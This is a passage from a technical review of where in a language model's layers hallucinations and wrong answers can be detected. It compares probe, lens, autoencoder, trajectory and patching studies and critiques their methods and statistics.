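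The scores were much lower on ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict the rest, for example when a bald character goes for a haircut. In the layer sweep, Gemma-2-9B reached an F1 of 0.70 at its best layers and Gemma-2-27B reached 0.84. If half the endings are contradictory, a detector that flags every story has an F1 of 0.67, so Gemma-2-9B barely improves on that. A separate comparison of detectors gives 0.75 for Gemma-2-9B, which is still weak.

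A further experiment suggests why the two tasks differ so much. O'Neill and colleagues ran a probe over a million passages of ordinary text and found that those with the lowest hallucination scores were full of repetition, such as repeated phrases and quotations. A faithful summary also repeats its source, while a made-up detail introduces something new. The probe may therefore partly measure whether a sentence repeats earlier content. That would help it detect made-up details, but not a contradiction built from things the story has already mentioned. The probe cannot simply be matching words, though, because a detector based on word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42 when moved from one news dataset to the other, while the probe lost very little.

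O'Neill and colleagues also estimated which parts of Gemma-2-9B contribute to the score of a probe at layer 10. On all three datasets, the MLPs at layers 7 and 8 raised the score and the MLP at layer 9 lowered it. They describe this as late-layer activity, but all three layers are in the first quarter of the network. A probe at layer 10 can only receive contributions from earlier layers, so this analysis can't show what the layers on the long plateau add.

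Training also affects how readable the signal is. After Gemma-2-9B trained on 1,000 stories with correct endings, a new probe's F1 on ContraTales rose from 0.75 to 0.89. (The team also steered a model with the probe's direction, a causal test that does not depend on these detection scores.)

### Predicting errors before the answer

At the end of the prompt, a probe can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question wrong. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev therefore trained their probes to predict a probability. They had each model answer each question ten times and used the share of wrong answers as the target, so four wrong answers gave a target of 0.4. Each prompt contained a passage and a question, and each probe combined the hidden states of all the prompt tokens at one layer.

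The paper tests only five layers in each of five models: the first, the last, and those one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through. Intermediate layers usually scored among the highest, but the best layer varied with the model and dataset. The paper plots the scores for each layer but doesn't tabulate them. In a 32-layer model the tested layers are about eight apart, so if layer 16 scores best, the true peak could be anywhere from layer 9 to layer 23.

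The benefit of probing after the answer rather than before it depended on the task. For Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in the passage, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.802 before the answer and 0.834 after it. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, the figures were 0.588 and 0.727. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the probe for Qwen3.5-9B did better before the answer than after it (0.815 against 0.773).

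Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found a much weaker signal. They put 500 trivia questions, without a passage, to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and read the hidden states at the last prompt token and over the next four tokens. Even at the best token and layer, AUROCs were 0.583 to 0.726. The best layer's relative depth ranged from 0.09 to 0.85.

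Chance could explain much of that range. Pythia-160M answered only 48 of the 500 questions correctly, so a useless probe's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.044. The model's best AUROC across many combinations of layer and token was 0.583, less than two standard errors above 0.5. The larger models had more balanced labels, but their signals were still weak enough for sampling error to move the peak a long way.

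In the five largest models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better detector than the probe. In Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.671 for the probe. But the probe can work before the model writes anything. Roy and colleagues report that the probe's signal was strongest at that point in two models, falling over the next four tokens from 0.663 to 0.580 in Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.012) and from 0.630 to 0.601 in Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.038). Neither result survives the Holm-Bonferroni correction for seven tests, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.007, although Roy and colleagues write that the first does.

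### Answers and tool calls the model has written

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions from memory and used GPT-4o to mark the answers against reference answers. They trained a small detector at every layer. On WebQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, the detectors performed best near layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and layer 28 in Gemma-3-4B. The paper lists 35 layers for Gemma, probably counting the embedding, since the model has 34. Gemma's curve fluctuated considerably.

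The detector can use the question alone or the question and the answer. The sweep probably used hidden states that include the finished answer, because its peak AUROC for Qwen, 0.877, matches the paper's result for the question and answer together, while the question alone gave 0.840. Adding the answer improved the AUROC for every combination of model and dataset, including Qwen on TriviaQA, where it rose from 0.873 to 0.940.

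Bhatnagar and colleagues attribute the decline in the last layers to the model discarding its confidence signal as it prepares the next token. Their curves are compatible with that, but new content in the stream can also make a signal harder to read by interfering with it. Training a detector at each layer can't distinguish the two explanations.

Their detectors transferred between datasets much better than the probes Lee and colleagues tested on supplied answers. With the layer fixed at 19 in Qwen and only the question as input, most AUROCs on a new dataset were between 0.72 and 0.88. One likely reason is that the label in every dataset was whether this model answered the question correctly. The detectors were also small transformers, which can combine information from many tokens.

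Models can also make errors in tool calls, the structured requests they write to run functions such as payments or searches, and a wrong call may take effect before anyone reads it. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that how well linear probes detected these errors varied with the layer, the model's size and its post-training. Probes from middle layers could also detect kinds of error that were absent from their training data.

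*Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (2026) compared detectors across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. At 3 billion, a probe on attention patterns at individual layers had an AUROC of 0.957, slightly higher than the 0.947 of a probe on hidden states. At 8 billion, the signal was spread across all 32 layers, and a method combining measurements from the whole network did best, at 0.888. At 14 billion, the signal was concentrated again, and the attention probe led 0.917 to 0.882.

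If this pattern is general, the best layer in a small model is a poor guide to the best layer in a larger one. But seven models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between them. The study recommends matching the detector to the model's depth and type of attention, so the change at 8 billion parameters may reflect that model's design rather than its size.

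### Unfamiliar names

A model may detect that a name is unfamiliar before it reaches the end of the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in Gemma 2 models using the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked the models for facts about each one, such as a player's place of birth. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

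They used sparse autoencoders rather than a probe. These networks rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of a list of thousands. They recorded which directions were active at the last token of each name. A direction's separation score is the share of unknown names that activate it minus the share of known names that do, or the reverse for a direction that marks known names. A direction that is active for 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.85. Used as a yes-or-no detector, it would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.85)/2, or about 0.93.

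In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the best separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The directions that worked for all four kinds of name were also in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested the directions on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" directions were active more often for these titles, and the "known" directions less often.

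Each layer has its own autoencoder, so differences in autoencoder quality could affect the curve's shape. Leaving out half-known names also makes the two groups easier to separate than they would be in ordinary use. The score describes the name and doesn't show whether the model's answer is wrong.

The relatively early peak fits what Ferrando and colleagues found about how these models recall facts. Attention in the early layers combines the parts of a name at its last token. Attention in later layers moves facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Recognition of a full name could hardly be readable at its last token before the parts are combined there.

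### The peaks side by side

The table includes the studies that report where in the network the signal was strongest. For supplied answers, it shows only linear-probe results and leaves out the synthetic dataset.

| Study | Model | Label | Token | Best layer | Depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | False supplied answer | Last answer token | 13–17 of 32 | 0.41–0.53 | AUROC 0.914–0.998 |
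| Aiersilan | Mistral-7B-Instruct | False supplied answer | Last answer token | 14–18 of 32 | 0.44–0.56 | AUROC 0.904–0.998 |
| Aiersilan | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | False supplied answer | Last answer token | 19–20 of 28 | 0.68–0.71 | AUROC 0.915–0.997 |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | False supplied answer | Last token | 12–14 of 32 | 0.38–0.44 | AUROC 0.937–0.963 |
| Lee and colleagues | Mistral-7B | False supplied answer | Last token | 14–16 of 32 | 0.44–0.50 | AUROC 0.940–0.960 |
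| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | False supplied answer | Last token | 18 of 28 | 0.64 | AUROC 0.943–0.961 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Made-up detail in a summary | Final full stop | Plateau, 17–37 of 42 | 0.40–0.88 | F1 0.95–0.98 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | Five models, up to 9B | Share of wrong sampled answers | All prompt tokens | Often intermediate (five depths tested) | Varies | AUROC 0.59–0.86 |
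| Roy and colleagues | Seven models, 0.1–7B | Wrong generated answer | Last prompt token and next four | Varies | 0.09–0.85 | AUROC 0.58–0.73 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Wrong generated answer | Question and answer | About 20 of 28 | 0.71 | AUROC 0.877 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Wrong generated answer | Probably question and answer | About 14 of 32 | 0.44 | AUROC 0.828 |
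| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Wrong generated answer | Probably question and answer | About 28 of 34 | 0.82 | AUROC 0.831 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Unfamiliar entity | Last token of the name | About 9 of 26 | 0.35 | Separation score, not AUROC |

The scores cannot be used to rank the methods, because supplied false answers often differ from true ones in ways that a model's own mistakes do not, and because F1 and AUROC are on different scales.

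### Why the peaks do not mark one shared site

The model family seems to predict the depth of the peak at least as well as the type of label does. Qwen2.5-7B peaks at layers 18 to 20 for both supplied and generated answers. The Llama models peak at layers 12 to 17 for supplied answers and at about 14 for generated ones. The families still differ when layers are compared by relative depth, with Qwen's peaks at 0.64 to 0.71 and Llama's at 0.38 to 0.53.

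Lee and colleagues' test on generated answers is evidence against the idea that each model family has a layer that represents hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction that marks supplied false answers did no better than guessing when applied to the model's own answers. Two signals can therefore be easiest to read at nearly the same depth but have different directions.

A more modest explanation is that many properties of a text become easy to read at about the same depth, after the last token has collected information from the earlier ones and before the model is mainly preparing the next token. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers outperformed the last one on nearly all of 32 tasks, most of which had nothing to do with truth. Repeating each hallucination sweep on the same texts and tokens with an unrelated label, such as the topic of the question, would test this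 explanation. If both curves peak at layer 18, the peak is not specific to hallucination.

The peaks also differ in the token at which the signal is read. The layer 9 signal in Gemma-2-2B is read at the end of a name, while most of the others are read at the end of an answer. Recognising a name could be an early step towards predicting an error, or the two signals could be largely separate. To find out, a researcher would have to measure both signals in the same model on the same questions.

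Finally, a signal becomes readable before its score peaks. O'Neill and colleagues report that their direction generally emerges by layers 8 to 12, well before Gemma-2-9B reaches its score of 0.98 at layer 17. The layer where a signal "appears" therefore depends on what score counts as readable.

### Models above 27 billion parameters

Layer-by-layer results are scarcer for large models. The largest model in the sweep by O'Neill and colleagues has 27 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tested 25 models with up to 70 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC at the best layer rose from 0.953 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.979 in the 70-billion-parameter one. They describe the improvement with size as monotonic, but on one set of dialogues the score fell from 0.970 to 0.965 between the same two models. Their breakdown for the larger models gives scores but not the best layers.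 Bhatnagar and colleagues report results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but no best layer.

O'Neill and colleagues found that the best layer tends to be deeper in larger models. Larger models usually have more layers, so a higher layer number need not mean a greater relative depth. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also raise the possibility that the best layer shifts with model size, but they leave the question open. Even if the relative depths for supplied answers in Llama, Mistral and Qwen carried over exactly to an 80-layer model, the best layer could be anywhere from 30 to 57, so a researcher would still need to run a sweep.

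## Following correct and incorrect answers through every layer

The peaks compared so far come from different studies, so differences in models, texts and labels could explain why they lie at different depths. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by applying several measurements to the same runs of the same model, using questions that have one correct answer. The depths they indicated still differed by roughly half the network.

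### Three runs per query

Marín wrote 300 queries about transport, medicine and finance, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. One is about which number to dial for an ambulance in the US, with "911" as the correct answer and "999", the British number, as the incorrect one. Seven models with up to 13 billion parameters processed each query three times: with the correct token added at the end, with the incorrect token, and with neither. Because Marín supplied both answers, the study shows how models process answers, not how they choose them.

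At every layer, Marín took the hidden state at the last token and subtracted the state from the no-token run. This gives two displacements, d⁺ for the correct answer and d⁻ for the incorrect one. If their lengths are a and b and the cosine between them is c, the squared distance between their end points is

|d⁺ − d⁻|² = (a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

The first term comes from the difference in length and the second from the angle. With lengths of 10 and 10.55 and a cosine of 0.65, the terms are 0.3 and 73.9, so nearly all of the separation comes from the angle.

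Those numbers are close to what Marín found. The average cosine was 1.00 at the embedding and fell to between 0.65 and 0.80, depending on the model, or an angle of about 37 to 49 degrees. The mean lengths for correct and incorrect answers stayed within 5.5% of each other. Marín concludes that models separate right from wrong answers by rotation, not scaling.

The matching mean lengths rule out a large, consistent difference in displacement length between correct and incorrect answers, but they don't show that the two lengths are equal within each pair. If the correct answer's displacement were 30% longer for half the queries and 30% shorter for the other half, the means would still match. Two sets of arbitrary answers would probably have similar mean displacement lengths too.

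The hidden states of the correct and incorrect runs also diverge on queries that require no factual knowledge. Marín included 52 of these neutral queries and expected no divergence on them. In LLaMA-2 13B, the cosine between the two runs' hidden states fell from 0.99 to 0.49 on queries that need specialised knowledge, and to 0.59 on neutral ones. About 80% of the fall therefore also occurs on neutral queries.

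The starting value of 1.00 is also odd. At the embedding, a hidden state depends only on the token at that position, and "911" and "999" have different embeddings. An average cosine of 1.00 means that nearly all pairs ended in the same token. This may be because the answers were full sentences ending in a full stop, like the examples in Marín's appendix. One of these recommends acetaminophen to a patient on warfarin and explains the risk of bleeding with aspirin. If the models were given answers like these, the two runs differ in a whole explanation, and the angle partly measures how different two sentences are.

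The same problem affects a result about attention. Marín reports that correct answers attend more than incorrect ones to words that carry the factual constraint (a share of 0.62 against 0.46 in LLaMA-2 13B). In the financial example, these words include "default", "inappropriate" and "retiree", which appear only in the correct answer.

Marín also trained a probe at each layer to tell correct from incorrect answers, and used the logit lens to compare the two answer tokens. The lens reading is the correct token's share of the two tokens' combined probability, so 0.5 means no preference. The table gives results for three of the models, including the depth at which each extreme occurs.

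| Model | Lowest displacement cosine | Highest probe accuracy | Lowest share for the correct token, incorrect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.68 at 0.35 | 0.85 at 0.35 | 0.08 at 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 at 0.50 | 0.82 at 0.47 | 0.08 at 0.91 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.77 at 0.50 | 0.79 at 0.21 | 0.32 at 0.88 |

Across the three models in the results, probe accuracy peaked at depths of 0.21 to 0.52 and then declined, though the decline was not significant in any single model. The peak locations are approximate because accuracy varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between folds. But sampling error can't plausibly move a probe peak from 0.35 to 0.85, so the gap between the probe and the lens in LLaMA-2 13B is real.

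The results leave out the seventh model, Qwen2-1.5B. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, all of Qwen2's readings were at chance, and Marín suggested that factual processing appears abruptly between 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters. Marín also reported there that the probe had only one valid layer in Qwen2, which points to a failed measurement. Marín was right to exclude the model in the July revision, and without it there is no evidence for a threshold.

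### Rejecting a fact or repeating a token

In the incorrect run, LLaMA-2 13B reaches a point where the lens gives the incorrect token about 11.5 times the probability of the correct one. Marín first called this active suppression, in which the model retrieves the correct answer and then lowers its probability. A simpler explanation is that the model predicts text consistent with its context. Once "999" is in the text, a continuation that repeats it is more likely, regardless of what information the model stores about emergency numbers.

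The lens itself can add to this effect. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that, in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranks the input token first in more than half the layers.

A rough calculation shows how far repetition could explain the numbers. Suppose the lens's log-odds for the correct token are the sum of a knowledge part k, which favours the correct token in both runs, and an echo part e, which favours whichever token the experimenter supplied. The log-odds are then k + e in the correct run and k − e in the incorrect run. In the correct runs, the correct token's share rose to between 0.77 and 0.90 at a depth of about 0.8. A share of 0.90 gives log-odds of 2.2, compared with −2.4 in the incorrect run, so k is −0.1 and e is 2.3. With a share of 0.77, k is −0.6.

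The lens reading would then be almost entirely echo, with no sign that the model favours the correct answer. The calculation can't prove that k is zero, because it treats average shares as if they came from a single query and uses two readings from slightly different depths. The models may well have learned many of the answers, but this measurement doesn't show it.

Two controls would help to decide, and the study has neither. The first is to supply an unrelated token, such as "blue", and compare it with "911". If the lens favours "blue" just as strongly, the model is going along with its input. If the correct token falls further after a wrong answer than after an irrelevant one, something specific to the wrong answer is involved. The second control is to read the lens in the no-token run, which shows whether the model preferred "911" before it saw any answer. A model can't suppress a preference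 it never had. (Marín's patching tests, which found no single layer responsible, don't distinguish the two explanations.)

### Where probes and lenses disagree

Other studies have also found that a probe can read a label before the lens shows the matching word. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of how Qwen2.5-Omni-7B represents emotions, probe scores levelled off at layer 20, but the word for the emotion typically did not enter the lens's top 50 until layer 23.

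The order can vary, however. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) used 30 items to compare three ways of reading which of two answers a model favours. A logit-lens-style reading showed a preference first, at a median of layer 4.5. A direction the study had identified for the choice showed one at layer 11, and a measure based only on attention did so at layer 15. Each method needs its own threshold for when a signal has begun, so the thresholds may account for some of the spread.

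Sometimes the lens curve does not indicate a useful depth. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* found that the lens profile of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was flat across nearly all layers. A linear probe at layer 27 still predicted a label with an accuracy of 0.507, compared with 0.25 for chance.

Part of the lateness comes from the coordinates the lens uses. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the raw lens showed a model preparing the word "worst" only at layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens, which corrects for the coordinates, showed this starting six layers earlier.

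Results from a tuned lens can depend on the text used to train it. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ in one element, such as a negation, and measured how far the middle layers lean towards the wrong answer before the final layers correct it. The measured lean shrank with a tuned lens trained on similar sentences and returned with one trained on general text. Deng's explanation is that the first lens had learned to correct the effect under study.

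Deng then copied hidden states from the middle layers into a neutral prompt and checked which answer the model produced. For a Llama model, the lean measured 0.72 with the raw lens but 0.023 with the copying test. Deng therefore used only the copying test to compare model families.

The methods also give different results for individual items. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested whether the correct answer was still readable inside models when they answered incorrectly. Depending on the model, it was readable in 23 to 42% of failures with the logit lens, 33 to 43% with a tuned reader and 27 to 31% with a trained probe. It was readable with all three methods in only 10 to 16% of failures. A probe trained on random labels flagged 10 to 15%, so some of each method's positive results are probably false.

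### Computable and memorised answers

*MechLens* (Gao, 2026), a lens study, seems to contradict Poulis and colleagues, who found with truth probes that simple facts become readable at earlier layers than arithmetic. For each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, Gao recorded the first layer at which the correct answer's first token entered the lens's top 10. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this layer averaged 22.1 for questions about logical falsehoods and 28.0, with no variation, for questions about history, psychology and weather. Gao concludes that answers a model can compute appear earlier than answers it has memorised.

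The average of 28.0 can't distinguish facts that emerge late from facts the model hasn't learned or ranks below other answers. Gao records layer 28 for any answer that doesn't enter the top 10 before the last layer, whether or not it appears there. This applies to 702 of the 817 answers. Many of them may never enter the top 10, since the same model answers only 22% of the questions correctly in a multiple-choice test.

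Tracking only the first token could also produce the difference between categories. If most answers in one category begin with "No", an answer counts as found once the lens shows that word, which is common and suits many questions. In Gao's comparison task, judging whether a review is positive or negative, only 0.5% of answers failed to appear before the last layer. Gao takes this as evidence that late emergence is specific to facts, but the low figure could also reflect the task having only two possible labels.

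To check whether the logit lens had caused this result, Gao repeated the measurement with a tuned lens. The share of answers that did not appear before the last layer was almost the same, 85.7% against 85.9%. However, the average layer at which answers first appeared was 25.1 with the tuned lens and 27.3 with the logit lens. Since most answers count as 28 in both averages, the difference comes from the remaining 14%. These averages imply that those answers first appeared at about layer 8 on average with the tuned lens and about layer 23 with the logit lens.

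The share that did not appear before the last layer also varied with training. It fell to 37.3% in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, but was lower still in Mistral-7B, at 27.1%, even without such tuning.

Even if computable answers surface earlier, this need not conflict with the truth-probe results, because an answer becoming the top token is a different event from a statement's truth becoming readable. A truth probe uses one direction for all statements, whereas the lens uses a different direction for each answer, such as "Paris" for one question and "Rome" for another.

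Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the output step ignores it. The second sets the score for "Paris" and the third sets the score for "Rome". If layer 10 sets the first number and layer 27 sets the other two, a truth probe is perfect from layer 10 onward, while the lens shows nothing until layer 27. Conversely, the lens could show the right city for every question at layer 20 in a model that has no common direction for truth.

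*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) argues that high accuracy with the lens implies high accuracy with a probe, but not the reverse. The implication holds when every item uses the same few label words, such as "positive" and "negative", because the output directions for those words can serve as the probe. It doesn't carry over to factual questions, where each has its own answer and the probe's label is true or false. Marín's probe and lens measurements differ in the same way, since the probe uses one direction for all 300 queries and the lens uses a different pair of tokens for each.

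The tasks also require different processing. To judge "The city of Paris is in France", a model needs only to recognise that the two names belong together. To answer "Which country is Paris in?", it has to retrieve "France", bring it to the last token and express it in the output step's coordinates. To judge "37 + 15 = 52", it has to work out the sum and compare it with the supplied result. Gao's computable category contains logical falsehoods rather than sums, so the two studies don't rank the same tasks. A direct test would give one model the same facts and sums, both as statements to judge and as questions to answer, and use both a probe and a lens to sweep the layers for each format.

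### Change between layers as the signal

Some detectors avoid choosing a layer by measuring how the hidden state changes on its way through the network. The ICR score, from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, asks whether a layer's update at one token points towards the tokens that attention is reading:

1. Take the update, h(l+1) − h(l).
2. Project it onto the hidden state of each token in the context, and convert the results into shares that add up to 1.
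3. Compare these shares with the attention given to the same tokens, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical.

Suppose attention gives three tokens the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score is 0 if the update's shares are the same and 0.37 if they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues take a low score to mean that attention drove the update and a high score to mean that the MLP did. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average score was low in the first few layers, highest around layers 10 to 15, and lower again after layer 21. The pattern was nearly the same on four datasets.

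The calculation doesn't fully support the interpretation. Attention multiplies the hidden states of other tokens by learned matrices before adding them, which can change their direction. An update produced entirely by attention can therefore point away from the hidden states it came from and get a high score.

The ICR score from a single layer worked best as a detector at layer 11, with an AUROC of 0.769 on the HaluEval dataset. Linear probes on hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B peak at layers 18 to 20. The best layers need not match, because the ICR score describes how one layer builds its update, while a probe can use everything accumulated in the residual stream.

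The full detector, the ICR Probe, averages the score over all tokens at each layer and feeds these averages, one per layer, to a small neural network. Its AUROC ranged from 0.733 to 0.844 across four datasets and three models. It beat five other detectors in 10 of the 12 combinations. In the other two, trivia questions in Qwen and Llama, a classifier on ordinary hidden states did better.

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, keep far more of the update. They compute the vector h(l+1) − h(l) for every token at every layer, so a 50-token text in a 32-layer model gives 1,600 vectors. They feed these one by one to an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence while updating a memory. The LSTM classifies a supplied answer as correct or incorrect.

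Simple summaries of the same movement, such as its speed or curvature, were unreliable across datasets. The LSTM did better. Damirchi and colleagues trained it on one question-answering dataset at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on the others. For all eight training datasets, its average accuracy on new datasets was 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points higher than that of a linear probe at the middle layer.

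One result inflates the LSTM's lead over the linear probe after training on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The LSTM then scored 96.9% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, higher than the 85.1% it scored after training on BoolQ itself. Damirchi and colleagues don't explain this. Without BoolQ, the lead shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2.

Damirchi and colleagues argue that taking differences removes information that is merely stored in the stream, such as each word's identity, and leaves the reasoning process. Their own comparison gives this mixed support. The table shows average accuracy on new datasets.

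| Trained on | Linear probe, middle layer | LSTM on hidden states | LSTM on changes | Changes without their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 73.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 72.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% | 72.7% |

The LSTM trained on ordinary hidden states did better than the LSTM trained on changes between layers when the training data was ARC-Challenge, slightly better with ARC-Easy, and much worse with OpenBookQA. Most of the LSTMs' advantage over the probe therefore seems to come from reading many layers and tokens with a more powerful classifier. Taking differences removes little information, because an LSTM can learn to add a token's changes back together.

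The last column comes from a network that averages all the changes, ignoring their order. Its lower scores suggest that order matters, but the network also lacks information about which layer each change came from. Training the same LSTM with the layers shuffled would be a stricter test. When the LSTM received only the last token, its accuracy on new datasets fell to 73.7% after training on ARC-Challenge but stayed at 76.1% after training on ARC-Easy, so the benefit of reading every token also varies.

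The preprint's abstract calls the learned patterns "geometric invariants". The version that Damirchi and colleagues published in July 2026 calls them "structural patterns", which is closer to the evidence. Their method doesn't identify a layer at which correct and incorrect answers diverge, and they leave that to future work.

### The commitment layer

A stronger claim about depth is that a hallucination becomes inevitable at a particular layer. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, call this the commitment layer. They combine several interpretability methods, including patching, to build a network of concepts at each layer, with a strength for every link between two concepts. They then calculate

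DSS = strength of the links that fit the context / strength of all active links

DSS stands for distributional semantics strength. If a prompt mentions a forest and a trunk, the link from "trunk" to "tree" fits the context and the link from "trunk" to "car" does not. If the first link has a strength of 2 and the second has a strength of 6, the DSS is 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25.

Following the DSS through the layers identifies three points. At the onset, the DSS starts to fall as a wrong association appears. At the inversion, the wrong links become stronger than the right ones, so the DSS drops below 0.5. At the commitment layer, the DSS has collapsed and the wrong links have stopped growing. In one Qwen 3 example, the idea of money starts to compete with the idea of a river at layer 15, and the commitment layer is layer 28.

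Bhatia and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.863 between the average DSS and the hallucination rate. This supports the DSS as an indicator of error, but it is not evidence about the commitment layer, because they calculate that DSS from the final layer's network. The measure also requires someone to decide which links fit the context, which is close to knowing the right answer in advance.

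The evidence doesn't show that the error is irreversible at that layer. Every run that ends in a wrong answer has a last layer at which the wrong answer takes the lead, so a researcher who knows the outcome can always find one. These runs should be compared with runs in which the wrong answer leads for a while and then loses. Deng found many such runs. Across 17 models, the middle layers tended to lean towards the wrong answer on prompts that the models answered correctly at least 97% of the time.

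A model can therefore still answer correctly after an inversion in its middle layers. To show that a later layer is a point of no return, a researcher would have to strengthen the correct links before and after it and find that only the earlier change corrects the answer. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the competing pathways, and they call their account of them a testable hypothesis.

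## Whether the layers that reveal an error also cause it

Probes and lenses show at which layers an error can be detected, but testing whether the activity there affects the answer requires an intervention. Repeating the intervention at every layer gives a curve of causal effects to compare with the curve of probe scores. The table shows how patching, ablation and steering each change the hidden state (3, 4), for a direction of (1, 0).

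| Edit | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Replaces the state with one from another run, here (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Ablation | Subtracts the state's component along the direction, here (3, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Steering | Adds a multiple of the direction, here 2 × (1, 0) | (5, 4) |

A fair steering sweep needs a comparable strength at each layer. Hidden states grow longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length can make late layers look less influential than they are. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* scales the added vector to 12% of the hidden state's length. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, instead try five strengths at each layer and keep the one that works best on separate validation questions.

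### Patching and the recovery score

Patching studies often report how much of the difference between two runs a patch restores:

recovery = (patched − incorrect baseline) / (correct baseline − incorrect baseline)

Suppose the model's score for the token "911" is 8 in a run that contains the correct answer and 2 in a run that contains the incorrect one. If copying a hidden state from the first run into the second raises the score from 2 to 5, the recovery is (5 − 2)/(8 − 2), or 0.5. A patch that changes nothing has a recovery of 0, and one that restores the whole difference has a recovery of 1. Recovery can also fall outside this range. A patched score of 1 gives −0.17, and a patched score of 9.5 gives 1.25.

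The ratio becomes unstable when the two baselines are close. With baselines of 4.1 and 4.0, a change of 0.2 in the patched score gives a recovery of 2, so a few such items can dominate an average.

Marín applied this formula to three of the seven models in the study of supplied answers. Each patch copied the state entering one layer from the correct run into the incorrect one. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average recovery was about zero at every depth. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 on queries that need specialised knowledge, 0.07 on control queries and −0.06 on neutral ones. No band of layers gave consistent recovery in either model, and Marín concludes that no single layer accounts for the late preference for the incorrect token.

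The third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, recovered fully at every layer, including the first, and averaged 1.38 on control queries. Marín attributes this to a coding artefact and excludes the model. StableLM-2 keeps its layers in a differently named container, so the code may have inserted a nearly final state at every layer.

Both the null result and the diagnosis are open to doubt. If the two runs differ only in their last token, as described, then copying the whole state at that token from the correct run makes every later step identical to that run, because attention uses only the current and earlier tokens. Recovery must then be exactly 1 at every layer. At the first layer, the patch is equivalent to replacing "999" with "911" in the prompt, so a valid patch must recover the answer even there, contrary to Marín's argument. StableLM-2's averages above 1 still point to some fault, because a working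 patch would give 1 for every query.

If the answers were instead full sentences, recovery could start near 0, because in the early layers the state at the final full stop does not yet contain information from the preceding words. Recovery should still rise towards 1 in the last layers, since the final state at the last token determines the score. The average of −0.05 in the late layers of LLaMA-2 13B doesn't fit either design, so the patch may not have worked there. Patching the last token after the final layer would be a simple check, because recovery there has to be 1.

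Marín also discounts the effect in Mistral because its standard deviation is 0.96, but that figure measures how much the queries differ from one another. If the average of 0.32 covers all 182 queries of this type, its standard error is only about 0.07, so the average is clearly above zero. Marín is right, though, that the effect doesn't point to a particular layer.

Even a sound null result from single-layer patching shows only that the copied state isn't enough, on its own, to restore the answer. The layer may still contribute. Suppose two tokens carry the wrong fact, and either is enough to make the model answer wrongly. Patching either token alone gives a recovery of 0, but patching both gives 1. The decisive information may also be at a token the researcher didn't patch, or many layers may each add a small part of it. Marín accepts that the data can't distinguish a distributed mechanism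 from a local one that the patch missed, and proposes patching several consecutive layers at once and editing particular directions.

Successful patches also need careful interpretation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped whole hidden states at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B, just before the model mentioned a candidate answer in its reasoning. The swap often changed which candidate came next, but the eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The paper notes that the change in the next mention is close to expected, because the state just before a token has to contain whatever the later layers need to produce that token.

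### Why causal and reading curves differ

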